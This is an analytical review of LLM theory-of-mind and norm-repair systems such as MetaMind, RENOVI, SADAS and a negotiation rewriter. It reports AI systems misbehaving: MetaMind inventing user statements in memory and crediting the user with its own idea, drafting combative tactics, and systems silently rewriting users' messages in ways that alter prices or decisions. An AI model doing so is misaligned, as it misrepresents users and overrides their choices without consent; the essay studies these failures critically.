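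The algorithm adds a small constant, ε, to both probabilities before taking logarithms, presumably to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The published algorithm doesn't specify the value of ε, which matters when the probabilities are this small. A comparison between a 20-token and a 10-token hypothesis, both with the same per-token probabilities as before, shows the effect.

| ε | Information gain, 20 tokens | Information gain, 10 tokens |
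|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.11 | 4.05 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.57 | 4.05 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 3.96 |

Without ε, the longer hypothesis wins because every token adds to the ratio. With ε at 10⁻¹², the shorter one wins. At 10⁻⁸, ε is so much larger than either of the longer hypothesis's probabilities that the information gain for that hypothesis almost disappears. Whether the system interprets the employee as attracted or resentful could therefore depend on which hypothesis is longer and on a constant that a programmer added to prevent an error.

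If token probabilities are unavailable, a model rates the likelihood that the hypothesis is correct as "high", "mid" or "low", and the system converts the rating into a number, such as 0.9 for "high". These numbers suit the formula much better because the plausibility term affects the score again. But with only three possible ratings in context and three for the prior, there are at most nine different scores, so several hypotheses can easily tie. To get the prior, the system makes the same request with the message, conversation and memory left blank, so the model has to rate how well a hypothesis explains a missing message.

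Zhang and colleagues probably used ratings to get their published results. They tuned λ on ToMBench, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about mental states, and report the best accuracy with six hypotheses at λ = 0.64. If they had multiplied the token probabilities of ordinary sentences, almost any value of λ would have worked equally well.

### Scoring the user's words instead

A different approach is to estimate how likely the user would be to write the message if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem connects this to MetaMind's score:

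*P*(*h* | context) / *P*(*h*) = *P*(context | *h*) / *P*(context)

*P*(context) is the same for every hypothesis, so with accurate probabilities, MetaMind's information-gain term would rank the hypotheses by how well each one predicts the context. In practice, estimating *P*(context | *h*) directly makes the length and wording of the hypotheses matter much less, because the system scores the same words under every hypothesis.

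*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to track what a character in a text is thinking. A model proposes four hypotheses and then judges how likely the character's action or utterance would be if each were true, choosing from six options that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The system converts the answers into weights that add up to 1. Kim and colleagues found that these verbal ratings were more effective and more stable than token probabilities.

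Their method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0% on a set of questions about what characters in short stories believe. But on another benchmark's questions about a person's goals, all four models tested scored lower with the method than without it, although some recovered when they also reasoned step by step. The employee's remark raises this harder kind of question, about what someone wants or feels, and there is no story to settle the answer.

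*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares hypotheses about what the user needs. For each hypothesis, the system calculates the average log-probability per token of the user's reply, as if a user with that need had written it. Averaging avoids the tiny numbers that result from multiplying many token probabilities. The system then converts the averages into probabilities that add up to 1.

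Suppose the employee's sentence has 12 tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.30 if the employee admires the colleague and 0.25 if the employee is attracted to her. With equal priors, averaging the token probabilities gives admiration a probability of 55% and attraction 45%, while multiplying them gives 90% and 10%. The averaged figures are more cautious, which seems right for one ambiguous sentence. But with averaging, length no longer counts as evidence, so a long, detailed confession moves the estimate no more than a short remark with the same average.

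Xu and colleagues also checked their estimates against human judgment. Annotators saw the true description of a simulated user and two descriptions the system had inferred, and picked the better match. The system's choice matched theirs between 65.3% and 85.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### The missing fidelity term

Better probabilities wouldn't fix every problem in MetaMind's selection step. Zhang and colleagues do not raise the problems below, which are inferred from their formulas and prompts rather than from experiments.

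In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues say λ balances "contextual plausibility and social appropriateness" against how much the context informs the hypothesis. But neither term in the formula measures social appropriateness, so a hypothesis's score doesn't depend on whether it follows the rules. If the revision step fails to remove a romantic reading, the selection step won't catch it.

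The formula also has no fidelity term to measure how far the revised hypothesis has moved from the original. So "The employee admires her skill" gets the same score whether the original was "The employee is impressed by her" or "The employee is in love with her".

Most importantly, the unrevised reading is no longer a candidate. Suppose the employee had written earlier, "I haven't felt this way about anyone in years." Attraction might then have a probability of 0.8 against a prior of 0.1, for a score of 1.31, while professional admiration might have a probability of 0.1 against a prior of 0.25, for a score of −0.31. The system never compares the two, because the Moral Agent has already replaced attraction with admiration. If every other revised hypothesis scores lower, the system selects admiration, because it always takes the highest score and has no minimum.

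A system can reasonably use norms to infer intent, because people mostly follow norms, which makes them evidence of what someone is likely to mean. Employees probably don't often confide romantic feelings to an office assistant, so the system should treat attraction as less likely at work than among friends. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in principle, because they describe using the rules to decide whether to retain, reweight or revise a hypothesis. Reweighting is sound because a strong enough hint from the employee can still outweigh a low starting probability, whereas revision removes the possibility altogether.

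The simplest fidelity term would subtract a penalty from the score:

new score = score − μ · *d*(*h*₀, *h*)

Here *h*₀ is the original hypothesis, *d* measures the difference in meaning and μ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty would discourage large changes, but also good corrections of bad guesses. It seems better to keep the original hypothesis among the candidates and apply the office rule to the reply. The system could then conclude that the employee is probably attracted to the colleague and still not suggest dinner.

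### The reply check

The Response Agent writes its reply from the selected hypothesis, the social memory and the user's message. It then gives the reply a utility score:

*U* = β · Empathy + (1 − β) · Coherence

With β at 0.8 in the experiments, the prompt's scoring instructions give four components these shares of the total:

| Component | Share of *U* |
|---|---|
| The reply's emotion fits the user's | 32% |
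| The reply takes the user's perspective and preferences into account | 48% |
| The reply follows from the earlier conversation | 10% |
| The reply matches the selected hypothesis | 10% |

If *U* is below 0.9, the system goes back to the Theory-of-Mind Agent and tries again, up to three times. In the published examples, the system doesn't apply this threshold consistently. It sent one reply that scored 0.84 and withheld another with the same score.

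No component measures whether the selected hypothesis is correct. Suppose the employee is attracted to the colleague, but the system has selected professional admiration. Two possible replies score 0.93 for empathy and follow equally well from the conversation. "What did she do so well?" matches the hypothesis perfectly, so its total is 0.94 and it passes the check. "Is it getting in the way of working with her?" suits the employee better, but it scores only 0.2 for matching the hypothesis, so its total is 0.86 and the check rejects it.

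The empathy components draw on the user's own words, so they could catch a bad reinterpretation when the user's feelings are obvious. For example, a cheerful reply to an openly furious message should score poorly. The check is least likely to help when a message is ambiguous, which is when the system most needs to infer intent. The system also updates its social memory from its interpretations, so a mistake in one turn can affect later ones.

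Xu and colleagues' system can reply before it settles on one reading of what the user meant. It keeps up to three hypotheses and drafts several candidate replies. For each candidate, a model simulates how the user would react under each hypothesis. The system prefers replies for which these reactions differ more, as long as the replies also fit the advice it has stored from earlier conversations. The employee would probably answer "What did she do so well?" politely, whatever they felt. "What is it about the meeting that has stayed with you?" lets someone who is attracted, impressed or annoyed say so, without suggesting any of the three.

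On a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, keeping three hypotheses instead of one raised the average score from 80.9 to 82.9 out of 100. The gain is small, and the users were language models with largely fixed needs. A real employee may not know what they feel, or may not want to tell an assistant at work.

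## Does reinterpretation help, or does it hide what the user meant?

In the MetaMind paper, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time to measure what each contributes (ablation), using GPT-4 as the underlying model. When they removed the rule stage, the first agent's hypotheses went straight to the agent that writes the reply. They ran two sets of tests. One has eight kinds of multiple-choice questions about social stories, including faux-pas recognition, where the model has to notice that someone has said something awkward. The other is set in a simulated town, where characters pursue goals such as making an appointment or finding companions for an outing.

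| Version | Social cognition (average of eight tasks) | Faux-pas recognition | Social simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.8 | 73.3 | 39.4 |
| Full MetaMind | 80.5 | 83.9 | 73.9 |
| Without mental-state reasoning | 77.9 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Without the rule stage | 76.7 | 78.4 | 70.5 |
| Without the reply check | 79.1 | 82.0 | 57.8 |
| Without social memory | 75.4 | 76.8 | 63.9 |

All three scores fall without the rule stage, so it helps on these tests, though it is harder to say how much. The paper prints GPT-4's average on the stories as 71.5, but the mean of its eight task scores is 73.8, which the table uses. This correction cuts MetaMind's average gain from 9.0 points to 6.7. The drops from the four ablations add up to 12.9 points, nearly twice that gain, which means the parts depend on one another. So the 3.8 points lost without the rule stage don't measure what it would add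 on its own.

Besides the rules, the ablation also removes the step that selects a hypothesis and an extra round of reasoning by the model. A version that reviewed its hypotheses a second time with no rules in the prompt would separate these effects, but the paper doesn't include one. On persuasion stories, GPT-4 alone scored 65.0, while MetaMind scored 59.3 without the rule stage and 64.8 with it, so the rule stage only recovered points that the rest of the system had lost.

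In the simulated town, removing the rule stage lowered the score by 3.4 points, the smallest drop among the four parts. Removing the reply check lowered it by 16.1 points. The test had only 30 episodes.

SOTOPIA, a set of role-plays between characters whose private goals may conflict, tests rule-following more directly. GPT-4 judges the role-plays and deducts up to 10 points for breaking social rules or laws. MetaMind scored 0.00, the best possible result, both with and without the rule stage. GPT-4 alone scored −0.07, so there was hardly any rule-breaking to prevent. The stage may have helped a little on other measures, such as reaching goals (8.71 out of 10 with it, 8.43 without it). The printed overall scores are 4.10 with the stage and 3.90 without it, but a plain average of the seven measures gives 3.92 and 3.82. The same calculation reproduces the printed score for GPT-4 alone.

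The whole system helps less as the underlying model improves. On ToMBench's six mental-state abilities, MetaMind raised GPT-4 from 74.8% to 81.0%, but OpenAI's o3 only from 90.3% to 92.2%. Both models are old, and a current model would probably gain even less.

### A logical revision can still be false

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 review 500 revised hypotheses, and it judged 92% of them logically sound and clearer than before. Human experts then reviewed 120 of the 500 and reported an "accuracy" of 95%. The paper doesn't define accuracy here, but describes the revisions as logical, informative and in line with expert reasoning. The study didn't include the speakers, the only people who could say whether a revision was true.

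In a second study, evaluators ranked replies to 120 cases for clarity, depth and scientific rigour. They put MetaMind's reply first in 81 cases, DeepSeek-R1's in 24 and GPT-4.5's in 15. But a clear and thoughtful reply can still respond to something the user didn't mean.

The answer key for multiple-choice stories doesn't provide the missing check, because it only records what the test's writers decided a character meant, and the character can't object. The writers also put the correct reading among the options, whereas in a real conversation the system may never generate it, or may remove it during revision.

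Faux-pas stories also favour charitable interpretation. A faux pas is unintended by definition, so in any story that contains one, the speaker meant no offence. A system that always assumed innocence would explain these stories well but misread every deliberate insult, and the test would not reveal the problem.

A better test would collect ambiguous messages from real people, privately record what each person meant, and then ask them whether the original or the revised hypothesis came closer. Some of these people would need to have meant something romantic or hostile, because those are the cases a charitable revision gets wrong.

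### Three published failures

Zhang and colleagues publish three scenarios in which MetaMind failed. In each, the AI plays a character with its own interests, unlike an assistant helping an employee. The examples are still useful because they include the intermediate steps.

In the first, the AI and the user are analysts competing for one promotion. The user calls the AI's code untested and hopes it has fixed the bugs before the next day's pitch. The Moral Agent, which is supposed to apply norms, writes constraints that include "Seed doubt about user's metrics" and "Preserve aggressive posture". The system withholds its first reply, which scores 0.84. In the next round, the Moral Agent adds "Deliver final sting and end exchange", and the system sends a reply that ends "Better polish your excuses" and scores 0.93.

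Zhang and colleagues partly blame the narrow range of hypotheses. The system considered only one per round and missed that someone who wants to lead a team gains more by staying calm. They also fault the Moral Agent for concentrating on the insult, and this seems to be the more serious problem. Its constraints are tactics for winning a quarrel, and more hypotheses would not have helped much if it had kept writing constraints like these. A fixed rule against insulting colleagues would have given it a norm to apply.

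In the second failure, Alex (the user) and Jamie (the AI) are roommates deciding whether to renew their lease. Alex sends one message asking what Jamie thinks.

| Round | What the reply does | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions problems with dishes and noise, and asks about Alex's concerns | 0.86 | Withheld |
| 2 | Agrees that they must fix the problems first, and proposes a chore schedule, quiet hours and a trial of a few weeks | 0.88 | Withheld |
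| 3 | Calls the trial "a great plan" and is glad they are "on the same page" | 0.93 | Sent |

Alex had never mentioned dishes or noise. After the first round, the system also recorded in its social memory that Alex appreciates open dialogue about shared living spaces, a claim Zhang and colleagues count as invented. By the third round, the system attributed the trial period to Alex, although the idea came from its own unsent draft. The first reply was the best of the three because it at least asked Alex a question, but the score rose as the replies moved further from what Alex had said.

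The third failure concerns two hotel receptionists. The user asks the AI, which is playing a tired colleague, to cover a 7 am shift so that they can see their child's school play. The AI's first draft mentions being tired and suggests a swap, but the system withholds that draft. The reply it sends instead accepts the shift, arranges for the user to work on Friday evening and doesn't mention being tired. The user then asks for a 6:30 start and gets 6:45, and later asks to bring their son to work on Friday. The AI offers to ask the manager and, if she refuses, to cover the first hour itself.

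According to Zhang and colleagues, MetaMind fails to set boundaries as the requests escalate. They say it expressed its fatigue in the first exchange, but only the withheld draft did so plainly. The user therefore had little reason to stop asking. The three replies scored 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, as might be expected when the reply check gives most of its weight to empathy.

### MetaMind in emotional support

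Xu and colleagues compared their own system with a simplified version of MetaMind on three emotional-support benchmarks, using four open models. Other language models played the people in distress. They also tested a plain prompt that told the model to act as an experienced psychotherapist. In 12 comparisons of success rate or emotion score, the MetaMind version scored higher than the plain prompt in 10 and lower than Xu and colleagues' system in all 12.

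The table covers two of the benchmarks. The ESConv figure is the share of conversations that a judge model counted as successful. The Sentient Eval figure is the user's final emotional state on a scale from 0 to 100, with every conversation starting at 40.

| Model | ESConv, plain prompt | ESConv, MetaMind version | ESConv, Xu and colleagues | Sentient Eval, plain prompt | Sentient Eval, MetaMind version | Sentient Eval, Xu and colleagues |
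|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% | 28.5 | 21.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.2% | 39.6% | 40.1% | 25.4 | 26.9 | 36.5 |
| Seed-1.6-36B | 21.5% | 24.3% | 52.5% | 59.2 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.6% | 38.2% | 48.3% | 63.4 | 69.9 | 82.9 |

One of the MetaMind version's largest gains depended on which model simulated the user. With the Seed model on Sentient Eval, the MetaMind version led the plain prompt by 11 points when DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulator, the MetaMind version scored 49.0 and the plain prompt scored 50.2. A method that improves a model's understanding of people should keep at least some of its lead when the simulator changes.

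Xu and colleagues did not test their MetaMind version without the Moral Agent, so we can't tell from these results whether the rules helped or hurt. When they removed the modelling of user needs from their own system, its score with the largest model fell from 82.9 to 79.2. Removing the stored advice from earlier conversations lowered it to 70.5, about level with the MetaMind version. Most of their system's advantage over that version therefore seems to have come from the advice, which makes the results weaker evidence for probing the user's needs than they first appear.

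### The argument over charitable readings

Unfounded guesses about romance or hostility can do harm. An assistant that tells an employee they seem to be falling for a colleague may embarrass them, and if the employer keeps logs, someone else may read the guess. If the assistant interprets a colleague's short email as an attack, the employee may send a hostile reply. Wrongly assuming an innocent meaning often does less harm, because an employee who did want to talk about their feelings can say so in the next message.

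But some users can't easily restate what they meant. Suppose another employee writes, "He says I'd get better shifts if I were friendlier to him." The system's first hypothesis is that a manager is pressing her for sexual attention. If the rule stage recast this as a misunderstanding, the system might reply that he probably just wants a friendlier team, which is what he might well say himself if she complained.

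In the meeting example, the system interprets the user's words charitably, but here it extends that charity to the man the user is describing, which means discounting her account. She may conclude that she overreacted and not raise the matter again, in which case the system gets no feedback showing its mistake.

People mostly follow norms, but that is also a weaker reason for charitable interpretation here, because people report conduct that seemed wrong to them. Breaches will be far more common in messages that describe a colleague's troubling behaviour than in office conversation generally.

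### How models handle excuses and hints

The closest evidence on charitable readings of abuse comes from *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026). The researchers wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her location. She blames herself for refusing and asks for help writing an apology letter. The researchers sent versions of the message to seven models in nine languages and checked, among other things, whether each reply described the situation as control or coercion.

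In some versions, the woman excused her boyfriend by adding that his ex had hurt and cheated on him. With this excuse, the share of replies that named the control fell from 53% to 40% in Hindi and from 60% to 50% in Arabic. It stayed at 86% in Russian, and the fall in English, from 64% to 54%, was not statistically reliable. Across all languages, the excuse had no reliable effect. These percentages leave out GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined to write the letter in every language.

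A sympathetic story can make some models less likely to recognise control, though the better models were less affected. Chang and colleagues argue that models should not be less ready to recognise abuse because a language suggests a place where it is more tolerated. MetaMind's cultural rules could make a system less ready to recognise it by design, if the system "remapped" a partner's surveillance as devotion because people in some country see it that way.

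Models also respond less well when people only hint at danger. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compares explicit and implicit versions of conversations with users who have delusions. The average score for safety interventions was 2.89 with explicit wording and 1.55 with implicit. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one model acknowledged the risk in its first reply to 85% of prompts that disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but 27% of those that disclosed past suicidal thoughts. The model became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the user disclosed more.

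Threats show a similar pattern. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, simulated 2,160 crises based on 18 real cases. In one, a girl describes shoving her father into a table and says the house listened to her for the first time. Of the four models tested, only GPT-5 improved the situation. The other three validated the violence or refused to engage. GPT-5's replies helped in 76% of early-stage turns, when the signs were subtle, compared with 26% to 44% for the other models. At the fourth stage, GPT-5's replies helped in 93% of turns. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because it also wrote the users' messages and a smaller version of it graded the replies.

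Correctly inferring what a user means doesn't guarantee a good reply, because the model also has to use that inference when it replies. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that models often gave neutral, factual answers to indirect messages that they could label as a crisis when asked to classify them.

Most of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones can do much better. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the risk in 96% to 98% of posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini recognised it in 50%. None of these studies tested a reinterpretation stage or a report of workplace harassment, but they suggest that the weaker models already tend to underreact to indirect signals. A stage that softened their interpretations further would probably make this worse.

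### Asking the user

A system that is unsure what a message means can ask. Whether it should depends on the cost of each possible mistake as well as on which reading is most likely. Suppose that dismissing a true report of harassment is nine times as bad as treating an innocent remark as harassment, so the costs are 9 and 1. Asking costs 0.3 in time and annoyance, and for simplicity the answer always settles the question. If *p* is the probability of harassment, the expected costs are:

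- **Assume a misunderstanding:** 9*p*
- **Assume harassment:** 1 − *p*
- **Ask:** 0.3

| *p* | Assume a misunderstanding | Assume harassment | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Assume a misunderstanding |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Assume harassment |

With these invented numbers, asking is best whenever *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.70. When *p* is 0.20, a system that chose the most likely reading would assume a misunderstanding, which is the worst of the three options. MetaMind's selection score doesn't account for how much harm a wrong choice would do.

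Experts on self-harm also recommend asking. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *VEILED-SH*, consulted ten people with mental-health training in Singapore about indirect expressions of distress, which can be hard to interpret out of context. For example, "Work is killing me today" is usually harmless, while "barcode" can be local slang for self-harm scars. The experts stressed the need to ask for clarification when a single message leaves the situation uncertain, and warned against treating refusal or referral to other help as right for everyone.

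Tan and colleagues tested five models and found that they offered support more reliably than they asked clarifying questions. The models provided support or validation 90.5% to 99.9% of the time when the reference standard called for it, but asked a clarifying question only 60.0% to 82.5% of the time when the standard called for one. These figures are approximate because the standard came from automated profiles, each based on one practitioner's labels for 30 cases, and other models did the scoring. The practitioners also disagreed a good deal. On average, two practitioners from the same field agreed on only about half of all the labels that either chose.

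Questions can irritate people, especially when there are many of them. Xu and colleagues' system stored advice from its practice conversations to avoid repeatedly questioning defensive users. They also write that guarded users may feel interrogated by direct questions. A question can also contain the same charitable assumption as a bad reinterpretation. Asking the employee "Could he have meant it as a joke?" encourages her to withdraw her report, while "What happened when he said that?" does not suggest an answer.

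The system can ask and help in the same reply, which Tan and colleagues allow. To the employee whose shifts depend on being friendlier, it could write, "That sounds like pressure, and you don't have to put up with it. Has he said what he means by friendlier?" If she answers that he wants her to smile at customers, the system can drop its first hypothesis. Even if she doesn't want to answer, she has been taken seriously.

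## How does a system repair a person's message that breaks a norm?

Some systems revise a message that one person is about to send to another, sometimes without the sender knowing that it changed.

*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this task, a set of Chinese dialogues in which each line that breaks a norm comes with a remedy and an explanation. The norms cover seven everyday acts: apologising, criticising, greeting, persuading, requesting, thanking and taking leave.

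### Expectations and adaptation

The benchmark draws on two theories by the communication researcher Judee Burgoon. Expectancy violations theory explains how people react to behavior they did not expect. They judge whether the surprise is good or bad and how serious it is, and their opinion of the person responsible affects that judgment. The textbook site A First Look defines an expectancy as what people predict will happen, which may differ from what they want. The site also lists "communicator reward valence", which combines a person's good and bad qualities with their power to reward or punish the other person later. People may therefore forgive a curt message from a helpful colleague but feel insulted by the same message from a rival.

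Burgoon's *Interaction Adaptation Theory* describes how people in conversation adjust their words, voices and gestures to each other. Each person compares the other's behavior with what they need, expect and want. People tend to match behavior that is better than this, and often compensate for behavior that is worse, for example by staying calm with someone who is shouting. Zhan and colleagues apply the tendency to match to norm breaches, so that in their view someone who breaks a norm should then move closer to what the listener expects.

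The theories explain why breaking a norm can be harmful, but they give little guidance on what to write instead. They also concern what a particular listener expects, whereas the benchmark's labels depend on general rules for Chinese culture. For example, if a manager and an employee have exchanged blunt messages for years, another blunt message wouldn't surprise either of them, even though it breaks the rule.

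### The four tasks

Suppose a junior employee in Shanghai writes to their department head, "Approve my budget today. It's due at six." The benchmark divides repairing such a message into four tasks.

1. Detection: the system classifies the line as a request and decides whether it breaks the rule for requests. The rule is that status, power, age, gender and familiarity affect how people ask, and that a politeness marker is preferable. A bare order to a superior breaks it.
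2. Impact estimation: the system rates the breach as high-impact if it would probably cause serious harm, such as anger or a damaged relationship, and otherwise as low-impact. Zhan and colleagues tried other scales but chose two levels to get annotators to agree.
3. Remediation: the system rewords the line or advises the sender how to follow the norm. It might propose, "Director Wang, sorry to trouble you. Would you have time to approve my budget today? It's due at six."
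4. Justification: the system explains the norm and why the new version follows it, so that the employee can avoid the next breach.

The rules favour people with higher status. Under the rule for criticism, superiors commonly criticise subordinates directly, while subordinates should be much more indirect. In the example, a subordinate tells a minister that there "seems to be a typo". A system that enforced this rule would soften complaints to a boss and leave the boss's complaints unchanged. The rule may describe the norm accurately, and little is lost if a minister misses a hint about a typo, but missing a hint about faulty brakes could be dangerous.

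### The dialogues and their labels

Fifteen university lecturers and students wrote 512 of the dialogues after passing an exam on the task. Each dialogue started from a given place, relationship, topic and set of norms. The writers then labelled the breaches in their own dialogues and wrote the remedies. ChatGPT generated another 8,746 dialogues, along with their labels and remedies.

Two inspectors reviewed all the human-written dialogues and 500 of ChatGPT's. The kappa scores for agreement were 0.55 for the type of norm, 0.68 for whether a line broke it and 0.59 for impact. The inspectors could not agree on the labels in 283 of the 1,012 dialogues (28%), and a chief annotator settled these. They could not agree on 19% of the human-written dialogues and 37% of ChatGPT's. If the 500 are typical, they would dispute roughly 3,000 of the 8,246 ChatGPT dialogues they did not review. But a dialogue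 counts as disputed even if only one of its labels is in doubt, so most individual labels may be sound.

### Detecting breaches, then and now

Zhan and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged lines that really are breaches) and recall (the share of breaches that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for a Chinese version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, after training on different dialogues.

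| Training data | Type of norm | Breach or not | High or low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 51.4 | 59.3 | 71.8 |
| ChatGPT's | 27.9 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| Both | 59.7 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

Training on about 300 human-written dialogues worked better than training on 8,746 from ChatGPT, although combining the two sets helped on two of the three tasks. GPT-3.5, without any training on the benchmark, scored 45.9 on identifying the type of norm.

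These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *CLUE*, Wu, Wu and Goldwasser (2026) tested newer models on detecting norm violations in Mandarin instant messages. Qwen3.5-9B scored 89.3 and the larger Qwen3.8-27B scored 97.1. They also trained a version of the smaller model to quote evidence from earlier in the conversation, and it scored 98.2. These scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because the messages are different and the models also receive a label for what the speaker is doing, such as making a request. The scores also weight each label by how common it is, so mistakes on a rare label have little effect. Even so, detecting a violation seems to be much less of an obstacle than it was. The test doesn't cover writing a good remedy.

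### Resolving the breach and keeping the message

Zhan and colleagues had ChatGPT write a remedy for each of 100 lines that broke a norm. Six annotators judged these alongside the human remedies and found that 96% of the human remedies and 87% of ChatGPT's resolved the breach. The explanations of why a remedy worked scored slightly lower, at 88% for the human ones and 82% for ChatGPT's.

Across the whole dataset, ChatGPT's remedies had an average length of 42.0, compared with 28.7 for the human ones. Part of the gap is due to ChatGPT's dialogues having longer lines overall. Compared with the average line in the same dialogues, its remedies were 48% longer and the human remedies were 38% longer. Both people and ChatGPT seem to repair a breach mostly by adding words.

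The annotators judged whether the remedy resolved the breach, but not whether it preserved the speaker's point. For the budget request, they would count "Director Wang, whenever it's convenient, could you please look at my budget?" as effective because it is polite. But it doesn't mention the deadline, which the employee will then miss.

One repair in the benchmark removes the speaker's request instead of making it polite. Two classmates eat out, and the one who pays for both says as they leave, "Remember to pay me back later." The benchmark's own remedy replaces this with "It's my treat", on the grounds that friends in China commonly cover small meals for each other and ask politely if they want the money back. A polite request for repayment would also have satisfied that norm, without the speaker giving up the money. Of the four small models given the same line, two kept the request for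 repayment, one left it out, and one asked the classmate to pay the bill.

### When a remedy changes the decision

Zhan and colleagues also allow remedies that change the speaker's decision. They write that advice is useful when a refused invitation needs to be accepted instead.

Suppose a department head invites an employee to dinner with a client, and the employee drafts, "No, I'm not coming." If the problem is the bluntness, a system could change the message to "Thank you for inviting me. I'm sorry that I can't join you tonight," which is polite and still refuses. "Thank you, I'd be delighted to come" is also polite, but it accepts an invitation the employee meant to decline, and the employee may have a child to pick up from school.

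In some cases the refusal itself breaches the norm. The employee may be new to the country and not realise that the dinner is in their honour, or may have refused only out of modesty. The system could write, "The director may take a refusal as a slight, because you are the guest of honour. Do you still want to decline?" If the employee then gladly accepts, the system has repaired a misunderstanding. But if the system writes and sends the acceptance itself, it replaces the employee's decision with one that fits the norm, even though it cannot determine why the employee refused.

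Advice and rewriting need different limits. Advice can reasonably question a decision, since the sender can ignore it. A rewriting system should leave refusals, commitments, amounts and deadlines unchanged, even if some rudeness remains.

### A live assistant

*SADAS* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that performs the four tasks during spoken conversations between people who don't share a language. In the user study, one person spoke English and wore a HoloLens 2, a headset that displays text in front of the wearer's eyes, while the other spoke Mandarin. The system transcribes each utterance, translates it and checks the translation for breaches.

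If the system finds no breach of a norm, it plays the translation. For a low-impact breach, it plays a remedy without asking the wearer. For a high-impact breach, the headset shows the original, the remedy and the justification, and the wearer chooses whether to send the remedy or the plain translation.

In 40 conversations of about 30 turns each, the system detected 25 low-impact and 117 high-impact breaches. The instructions allowed wearers to choose the remedy only if it was more appropriate than the translation and kept the meaning. They chose it for 56 of the 117 high-impact breaches (48%). They may have rejected the other remedies because they distorted the meaning, improved nothing or responded to a false alarm, but the figures don't separate these reasons.

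The system played the 25 low-impact remedies without asking the senders to approve them. If these were no better than the other remedies, the senders would have rejected about 13 of them. The decision to ask depends on how much the breach would offend the listener, but it should also depend on how much the remedy changes the message. Rewriting a trivial breach without asking gains very little and can still alter a price or a promise. It also slows the conversation. The average response took 1.5 seconds without a remedy and 6.7 seconds with a low-impact one, a long silence for two people talking face to face.

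Asking the sender to check a remedy isn't a complete safeguard either. The system is meant for people who don't understand each other's language, so the sender can check it only through another translation.

### Rewriting without telling anyone

Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, removed the choice. Two language models negotiated in Chinese, and one of them sometimes broke a norm, as instructed. A third model rewrote the messages that broke a norm before the other negotiator received them. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, with 100 negotiations per topic in each condition.

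| Topic | No breaches | Breaches, no rewriting | Breaches, best rewriting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product sale | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| House price | 78% | 60% | 76% |
| Salary | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Rewriting made up for much of the loss caused by the breaches. The 8-point gain for product sales could easily be chance, but the 16-point gain for houses probably isn't. Average prices and salaries also rose. This is the best argument for silent rewriting, because the sender got a better deal and the receiver was spared an insult. But these negotiators were models, with no reputation to protect or contract to honour afterwards.

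The best method chose examples for the rewriting model's prompt by scoring how well earlier negotiations had gone. Price had a weight of 0.7 in the score, and reaching a deal, trust and the business relationship had 0.1 each. The score did not include fidelity to the sender, although the prompt included an instruction to preserve the original meaning as far as possible.

In one negotiation, a seller responds to an offer of $30 by saying they hope to get "no less than $45 per unit". One of the weaker methods lowered this minimum to $40 in its rewrite. A rewrite from a version of the best method gave no figure and asked the buyer to consider "a slight increase in the price". Annotators scored the rewrites on a single question, which asked whether they corrected the breach "without altering the original intent". The best method averaged 2.43 out of 3. Because the question combined two criteria,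 a low score could mean either that the message was still rude or that its meaning had changed.

### Repair within the conversation

People can also repair a breach after it has happened, as Goffman described. *NormDial* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) labelled lines in Chinese and English dialogues as following or breaking a norm, but did not model what happens after a breach. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) added a type of dialogue called "Violation-to-Resolution", in which a speaker breaks a norm, recognises the breach and makes amends.

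Their dataset has 10,800 dialogues in American English, Chinese and Korean. In each language, 1,200 dialogues follow a norm, 1,200 break one and 1,200 break one and repair it. The dialogues cover 12 kinds of norm, with ten norms of each kind per language. GPT-4.1 turns a norm into a short scenario and expands this into a situation that specifies the speakers' relationship, feelings and tone. It then revises the Korean and Chinese situations by following an example that an expert has corrected, and writes the dialogue. The early revision is meant to catch problems such as wrong Korean honorifics before they spread through a conversation. This revision raised the average score for language from 3.59 to 4.91 out of 5 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese.

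Hong and colleagues also report "semantic fidelity" of 4.77 in Korean and 4.87 in Chinese. These scores measure whether the revised scenarios kept the intent of the first versions, so they don't show whether a system can keep the meaning of a real person's message.

The next table gives the share of repair dialogues in which each strategy appears.

| | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
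| Apology | 98.7% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Explanation | 91.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Empathy | 90.6% | 62.0% | 89.2% |
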